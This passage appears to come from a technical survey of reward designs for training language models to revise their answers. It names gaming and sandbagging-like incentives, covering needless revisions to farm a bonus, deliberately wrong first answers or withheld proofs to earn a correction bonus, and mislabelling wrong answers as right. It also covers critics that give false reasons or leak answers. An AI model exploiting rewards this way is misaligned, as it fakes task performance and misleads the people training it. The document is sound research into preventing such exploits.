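A bonus is harder to exploit if the model can't lower the standard it has to beat. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, use such a standard to train a model to revise its reasoning while it is still writing. Their method, PASR, has no complete first answer to score. Instead, a judge model scores the final answer from 0 to 1, and the training code compares that score with the average for several answers written without revision. The refinement reward is

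- +1 if the answer is clearly better than the average
- −1 if it is clearly worse
- −0.5 if it is about the same

The total reward also includes the judge's score and a reward for following the required format.

The γα test doesn't apply here, because the reward doesn't subtract the score of the model's own earlier attempt. Suppose the unrevised answers average 0.4 and two responses score 1, one correct throughout and the other after fixing an error. Both get the same refinement reward. Training still credits the whole response for the final answer, including the error, but making the error brings no extra reward.

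Han, Wang and colleagues intend the −0.5 to discourage unneeded revisions, but their formula has no separate case for a response without a revision. If the training code applies the formula to every response, a right answer to an easy question loses 0.5 whether or not the model revised it, so the penalty would do little to discourage revision in particular.

They also tested a version that rewarded any revision, helpful or not. The model exploited this by revising unnecessarily, and average performance over ten benchmarks fell from 61.7 to 56.2. On MATH, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 62.2%, below the untrained model's 68.4%. Comparing each response with one unrevised answer instead of several also gave 62.2% on MATH. A single answer may be unusually good or bad, so the model can gain or miss the reward by luck.

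### Charging for revisions

Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, took nearly the opposite approach to SCoRe by penalizing every revision. Their model writes an answer, judges it, and revises it if the verdict is "wrong". The first stage of reinforcement learning trains only the answer and the verdict. The second stage trains every token, including the first answer, on the final result plus a revision reward that depends on what changed.

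The table gives the second-stage rewards with the published settings, leaving out the reward for correct formatting.

| First answer | Next step | Revision reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | stops | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | revises and gets it right | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Right | revises and keeps it right | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | stops | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | revises and stays wrong | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Right | revises and breaks it | −0.5 | −0.5 |

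The first answer receives credit for a successful repair, as it would in SCoRe with a γ above 0. Getting the first answer wrong lowers the reward by 0.1 even when the repair works, so a model that reliably stops after a right answer has no incentive to start with a wrong one. But the penalty for unneeded revisions is larger. If the model revises more than a fifth of its right answers, a right answer earns less than 0.9 on average, and a wrong answer that it is certain to fix would earn more.

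The first stage makes this unlikely by improving the verdicts. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the share of correct verdicts on mathematics problems rose from 56.3% before training to 87.1%.

The rewards also discourage difficult repairs. If a repair succeeds with probability q, revising a wrong answer earns 0.9q − 0.3(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is above 25%. SCoRe's model fixed far fewer than 25% of its errors. Because a "wrong" verdict requires a revision, a model could earn more on a hard problem by labeling its wrong answer right. The second stage has no separate reward for accurate verdicts to prevent this.

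After both stages, the Qwen model scored 80.0% on the 500 MATH problems, compared with 77.0% after the first stage and 77.4% with ordinary GRPO. These scores are for final answers, so they don't show whether training on the revision reward changed the accuracy of first answers.

Several other designs limit the reward for failing first. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), a right answer on turn t earns γᵗ, so an early success earns more than a late one. A separate penalty for repeated answers discourages the collapse that SCoRe was meant to prevent. *ScRPO* (2025) puts earlier wrong answers into new prompts and gives the credit for a successful correction only to the model's reflection on what went wrong, so the wrong answer earns nothing.

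*ReflexiCoder* (2026), which trains models to revise code, is closer to SCoRe. It rewards each gain in quality in proportion to its size and penalises each decline. It also penalises a lack of progress, except when the program already has the highest possible score, to avoid encouraging needless changes. But a program that starts out perfect can't earn a reward for improving, so the rest of the reward has to encourage good first attempts.

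### First-answer accuracy after training

Jiang and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of first answers in mathematics. Their method, PAG, uses SCoRe's bonus but lets the model write a second answer only if it judges the first one wrong. No reward passes back from later turns to earlier ones, which is equivalent to γ = 0. They found this crucial for stable training.

The PAG paper compares its method with training on single attempts, plain training on two attempts and its own version of SCoRe. The table shows accuracy on the 500 MATH problems, averaged over 32 samples per problem.

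| Training | First answer, Qwen2.5-1.5B | First answer, Llama 3 8B | Final answer, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Final answer, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 28.7% | 52.4% | 26.6% |
| Single attempts | 61.6% | 32.4% | 62.4% | 32.4% |
| Two attempts | 62.1% | 33.3% | 64.0% | 35.4% |
| SCoRe | 61.9% | 32.0% | 63.9% | 35.2% |
| PAG | 62.2% | 35.1% | 65.2% | 36.7% |

Training on two attempts didn't noticeably harm first answers. The only loss relative to single-attempt training was 0.4 points, for SCoRe with Llama, while PAG gained 2.7 points on the same model. With a larger Qwen model, two-attempt training raised average first-answer accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks from 34.7% to 35.8%. Accuracy rose from 13.2% to 15.8% on the hard competition problems of AIME 2024 and fell from 36.5% to 35.3% on Minerva Math. Averaging over many samples doesn't remove the variation between training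 runs, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

Here, the model changed its answers more often with SCoRe's extra stage and bonus than with plain two-attempt training, but its final answers were no more accurate. Jiang and colleagues had to write their own version of SCoRe because the original code isn't public, and differences in the details may have affected the results.

Han, Wang and colleagues also had mixed results with SCoRe. It lowered a Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on MATH from 68.4% to 63.2% but raised a newer Qwen3 model's from 80.2% to 81.2%. This was a harder test than the original one because they trained on general questions instead of mathematics.

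When Cho and colleagues applied SCoRe's first stage to a small, 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, training collapsed and the reward fell to zero. They trace this to the model's habit, described earlier, of barely changing its code when it revises. Gemini's wrong second programs, by contrast, were nearly identical to its first ones only 32% of the time. Because the Qwen model's two programs were so similar, the penalty that held the first one steady also held the second one steady, while the reward pushed the second to change. After they taught the model to write two different programs, the same penalty no longer caused a collapse.

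### Proofs that end at the first success

Formal proof differs from ordinary mathematics because a proof checker can verify every attempt. Once a proof passes, there is no reason to ask for another, and this changes the calculation for a correction bonus. A proof that is right at once earns 1 and ends the episode. A failed proof followed by a valid one earns γ(1 + α), so failing first pays when

γ(1 + α) > 1

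With γ = 0.8 and α = 1, a model would earn 1.6 for failing first and then succeeding, but only 1 for succeeding immediately. The same settings were safe when the model always wrote two answers. The bonus would have to stay below 0.25 at γ = 0.8, and at γ = 1 any bonus would reward failing first. The same problem arises in code when the episode ends the first time the code passes the test suite.

The work on automated formal verification described earlier provides little evidence about whether a prover would learn to withhold a valid proof, because its model rarely repaired a failed attempt. Withholding a proof would increase the reward only if the model could reliably produce it on the next turn. A better test would use a prover that often repairs its failed attempts and compare its first attempts with γ set to 0 and with γ above the threshold.

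## Critiques, reflections and planted bugs

Critiques, and bugs that one model plants to give another practice, are meant to be followed by a repair, so rewarding them when the repair succeeds is close to rewarding what their designers want. Rewarding a failed draft for a later repair is riskier because someone may use the draft as it stands.

The median function fails on even-length lists, and a critique of it might be "average the two middle elements when the length is even". This comment can't pass or fail a test by itself, but if the repairer reads it and writes a passing program, the comment probably helped. Rewarding only the comment also doesn't encourage wrong drafts. In the formula for final accuracy, p + (1 − p)q, the comment can raise the repair rate q but can't change p, the accuracy of the first draft.

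### Rewarding the critic for the revision

In this section, a critic is a language model that comments on a draft, unlike the critics described earlier, which predict values. A repairer then revises the draft, and the critic's reward is the revision's score. The repairer usually stays fixed while the critic learns.

*RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023) trained a critic for GPT-3, a model more than 200 times the critic's size. The critic first learned from example critiques, then earned a reward based on how closely GPT-3's revised output matched a reference answer. The tasks were planning everyday activities, summarising passages and sorting words alphabetically.

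GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly at first. Critiques from the model trained only on examples lowered this to 38.9%, while critiques from the model trained with reinforcement learning raised it to 66.1%. But the fixed comment "Improve the answer." reached 65.9%, so the trained critic's advice added almost nothing. Correct critiques reached 75.9%, so a better critic could raise accuracy much further. On the planning task, the trained critic beat the fixed comment more clearly, with a word-overlap score of 22.1 against 15.8.

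*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to code. Its method, CTRL, starts with critiques that a model wrote after seeing test results, and trains a critic to write similar critiques without seeing the results. It then trains the critic with GRPO, which compares several critiques of the same draft by whether the revised program passes the tests. The critic and the model that revises the code both started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder.

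The table shows results on CodeContests after one revision. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Feedback | Final accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88% | – | – |
| Test results only | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critic after supervised training | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
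| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |

The trained critic did as well without test results as the untrained one did with them. Nearly two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from breaking fewer correct programs. Yet reinforcement learning hardly improved the critic's ability to judge whether a program was correct. Supervised training raised its F1 score, averaged over passing and failing programs, from 61.2 to 68.6, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 69.1.

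### Judging whether the draft is wrong

When no checker is available, the critic has to decide whether a draft needs changing. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three rewards based on the repair and found that none trained the critic to make this decision well.

| Draft and revision | Final result | Change in result | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
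| Right both times | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong both times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rewards produced overly cautious critics that protected right answers but fixed few wrong ones. The correction reward produced aggressive critics that fixed more errors but also broke more right answers. Each reward made the critic better at recognising either right drafts or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other.

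The arithmetic explains much of this. For a given draft, the first two rewards differ only by a constant, so the same critiques score highest under both. Suppose 60% of drafts are right, and asking for changes fixes 20% of the wrong ones but breaks 30% of the right ones. Under the first two rewards, a critic that can't tell right drafts from wrong ones would gain 0.08 and lose 0.18 per draft by always asking for changes, so it does better to be cautious. Under the correction reward, the penalty for breaking a right answer is only 0.2, so the loss shrinks to 0.036 and asking for changes increases the average reward.

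When the critic can't judge the drafts, caution therefore gives the best final accuracy. A critic that could judge them would score higher under all three rewards, but rewarding the result of a revision teaches that skill only indirectly. Xi and colleagues taught it directly, with a first training stage that rewards only a correct verdict on the draft. The second stage rewards a correct revision, adds 0.2 for a correct verdict, and penalises the critic for drifting too far from the first-stage model.

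| Training on mathematics | Final accuracy, 3B | Correct verdicts, 3B | Final accuracy, 7B | Correct verdicts, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – | 45.7% | – |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 58.4% | 85.2% |

On the MATH benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter model reached a final accuracy of 45.9% with the first stage alone and 47.6% with the second stage alone. Better verdicts helped, but the critic could learn much of what it needed from a reward for repairs with a small verdict bonus.

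A critic can also judge solutions accurately but give advice that barely helps to fix them. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *RefCritic* that supervised training raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen critic's verdicts on competition problems from 51.8% to 80.6%. After revision, however, the solver's accuracy was 15.0%, barely above the 14.4% it had without a critic. The critiques often located an error but gave only vague suggestions for fixing it.

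The method first rewards the critic for correct verdicts, then adds a repair reward equal to the share of revisions that succeed. The critic earns the repair reward only if the draft was wrong and the critic said so. Rewarding verdicts alone brought the solver to 18.5%, and further training with the repair reward brought it to 21.2%. With a stronger reasoning model, the repair reward added 1.2 points on these problems and nothing on two other benchmarks. The extra stage also meant more training, so the repair reward may not account for all of the gain.

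### When a successful repair is misleading

A capable repairer may fix a draft despite a bad critique, which is then rewarded for the fix. Comparing critiques of the same draft partly solves this problem, because an easy repair raises the reward for all of them. But a false comment that the repairer ignores still gets the same reward as a true comment that the repairer didn't need.

*RL4F*'s fixed comment and the fresh attempts that Liufu and colleagues tested both show how much of a repair's success can come from trying again. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) compares revisions guided by a critic with new attempts that use the same computing budget but no critique. The guided revisions improved the reward substantially more throughout training on a simulated shopping site and a set of science tasks, so the critiques there did contain useful information.

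Checking the critique itself is another safeguard. *RefCritic* checks only the verdict, so a critic can still earn the repair reward by correctly calling a draft wrong but giving a false reason. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) also scores whether the critique is valid and whether the revision follows it, makes the intended improvement, and is faithful.

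A critic can also earn the reward by stating the answer. That may be fine if the only goal is a working program, but the repairer is then just copying the critic's solution. Tang, Xiang and colleagues filtered their supervised training data to remove critiques that risked giving away solutions, but their later reward does not penalize giving them away.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a helper to rewrite a question before another model solves it. The helper earns a reward for a correct solution, minus a penalty if its rewrite makes the answer much easier for a judge model to predict. A similar penalty for critiques would need care, because any helpful comment makes the right answer somewhat more predictable.

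A critic trained with one repairer may not help another. The table shows accuracy after one revision in the CTRL experiments, where both critics started from the same Qwen model.

| Repairer | Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | untrained | 8.36% | 32.14% | 77.83% |
| | trained | 11.76% | 33.21% | 78.84% |
| GPT-4o | untrained | 20.24% | 35.36% | 76.67% |
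| | trained | 23.03% | 33.39% | 77.83% |

Training the critic helped Qwen on all three benchmarks. It also helped GPT-4o on two of them, so some of what the critic learned wasn't specific to Qwen, its training partner. On LiveCodeBench, though, GPT-4o did two points worse with the trained critic than with the untrained one. *No More Stale Feedback* updates the critic as its partner changes, which keeps the reward accurate for that partner but doesn't show that the critic's advice would help other models.

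A student who asks for a hint usually shouldn't receive the corrected program, even though it would guarantee a successful repair. In *Direct Repair Optimization*, Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas (2025) trained two small models to repair students' programs, then tested the models' explanations and hints. The reward covered only the repairs, so the experiment tests whether repair skill carries over to feedback.

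After training, the share of the Qwen model's explanations that were accurate rose from 49.6% to 59.8%, and the share of its hints that avoided revealing the solution rose from 78.2% to 88.3%. A Llama model first learned from a larger model's repairs and then trained on its own. Its share of accurate explanations rose from 37.4% to 59.4%, but its share of hints that kept the solution hidden fell from 67.8% to 51.9%. Two language models graded the feedback, so it remains unknown whether students would learn more from it.

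### Rewarding a reflection before a retry

In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025), a model that fails a task writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries again. If the retry succeeds, GRPO rewards only the tokens of the reflection, and the tokens in both attempts get an advantage of zero.

The experiments used two tasks with automatic checks. In function calling, the model has to choose the right software tool and fill in its parameters. In Countdown, it has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, as in 2 × 3 + 7 = 13. Training used only problems the model had failed at least once.

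| Task | Model | First try, before | First try, after | Two tries, before | Two tries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | Qwen2 1.5B | 32.6% | 48.6% | 34.8% | 52.9% |
| | Qwen2 7B | 66.4% | 72.2% | 69.4% | 77.3% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.9% | 68.7% | 70.9% | 74.9% |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.0% | 34.9% | 10.2% | 45.0% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 31.7% | 41.6% | 38.0% | 50.3% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 8.8% | 4.6% | 17.8% |

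First tries improved for every model in the results, although first tries earned no reward. Repair also improved, with the small Qwen2.5 model fixing 4.5% of its failures before training and 15.5% afterwards. But most of that model's gain in final accuracy came from better first tries.

Bensal and colleagues' other tests don't support their suggestion that training on reflections improves reasoning in general. Of the six models trained on Countdown, five did slightly worse on school mathematics problems afterwards and one improved by 0.1 points. The models more likely learned something specific to each task. A reflection on a Countdown problem can include a search for the right equation, and rewarding those tokens would train the model to solve the problem directly. However, the one reflection from a trained model that Bensal and colleagues show is short and general, which counts against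 this explanation.

The results don't compare the method with ordinary GRPO on first tries. They also include no retries without a reflection, so they can't separate the effect of the reflection from the effect of a second attempt. In *R³L* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model's retries after reflection beat its first attempts 73.9% of the time on household tasks and 36.5% on shopping tasks, but the same doubt applies because some retries would have scored higher by luck.

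*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) rewards more general lessons. A model reads a batch of an agent's attempts and writes new instructions for the agent. The model's reward is the agent's average score when it repeats the same tasks with those instructions. Instructions that give away the answers to those tasks could therefore score well and be useless elsewhere. The model's prompt asks for advice on future tasks, but testing the instructions on new tasks would be a stronger safeguard.

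### Planting bugs that are neither too easy nor too hard

*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) explicitly rewards a model for writing wrong but fixable programs. A generator receives a correct program and edits it so that it still runs but fails at least one test. If the program computes a median, for example, the generator might delete the code that handles even-length lists. A fixer then makes four attempts to repair the program.

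The generator's reward depends on the share of repairs that pass:

- 1 if the share is between 0.25 and 0.75
- −0.2 if it is 0 or 1
- −1 if the bug is invalid, for example because the program no longer runs

With four attempts, a bug therefore earns 1 if one, two or three repairs pass. If each repair succeeds with probability q, the expected reward for a valid bug is

1 − 1.2[q⁴ + (1 − q)⁴]

The reward is 0.85 at q = 0.5, about 0.21 at q = 0.1 or q = 0.9, and −0.2 at q = 0 or q = 1. Credit for a failed draft normally keeps rising as the draft becomes easier to fix, but this reward peaks in the middle because the fixer learns nothing from a bug it always or never repairs. As the fixer improves, the generator has to find harder bugs.

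The tests can't detect whether a bug resembles one a programmer would make, and during training the generator drifted towards difficult but unrealistic bugs. Choi and colleagues corrected this with 900 reference bugs written by people and by models. The generator gets a small bonus when its edits resemble the reference bugs more closely than its recent edits did. The fixer also trains directly on some of the reference bugs.

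They tested the fixer on bugs from four sources, using the same 127 programming tasks for each. The table shows the share of bugs the fixer repaired in one attempt.

| Source of the bugs | No training | Only the fixer trained | Plain self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.3% | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| A model, then edited by people | 30.8% | 30.7% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
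| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average of the four | 25.8% | 27.9% | 29.1% | 36.1% |

Most of the gain over plain self-play was on bugs from models. The difference on human bugs was less than two tasks. The similarity bonus alone raised the average to 30.9% and the reference bugs alone to 29.5%, so the method needed both. A separate comparison gives plain self-play an average of only 20.9%, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but anchored self-play was well ahead in that comparison too.

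In the main experiments, the generator and the fixer are the same model with different prompts. Training a model to write bugs on request could also affect the programs it writes when asked for correct ones, and Choi and colleagues don't report how often those programs are correct. Using two models would keep the training for planted bugs out of the model that people use. In their test, using two models lowered the average repair rate only from 35.5% to 34.8%.
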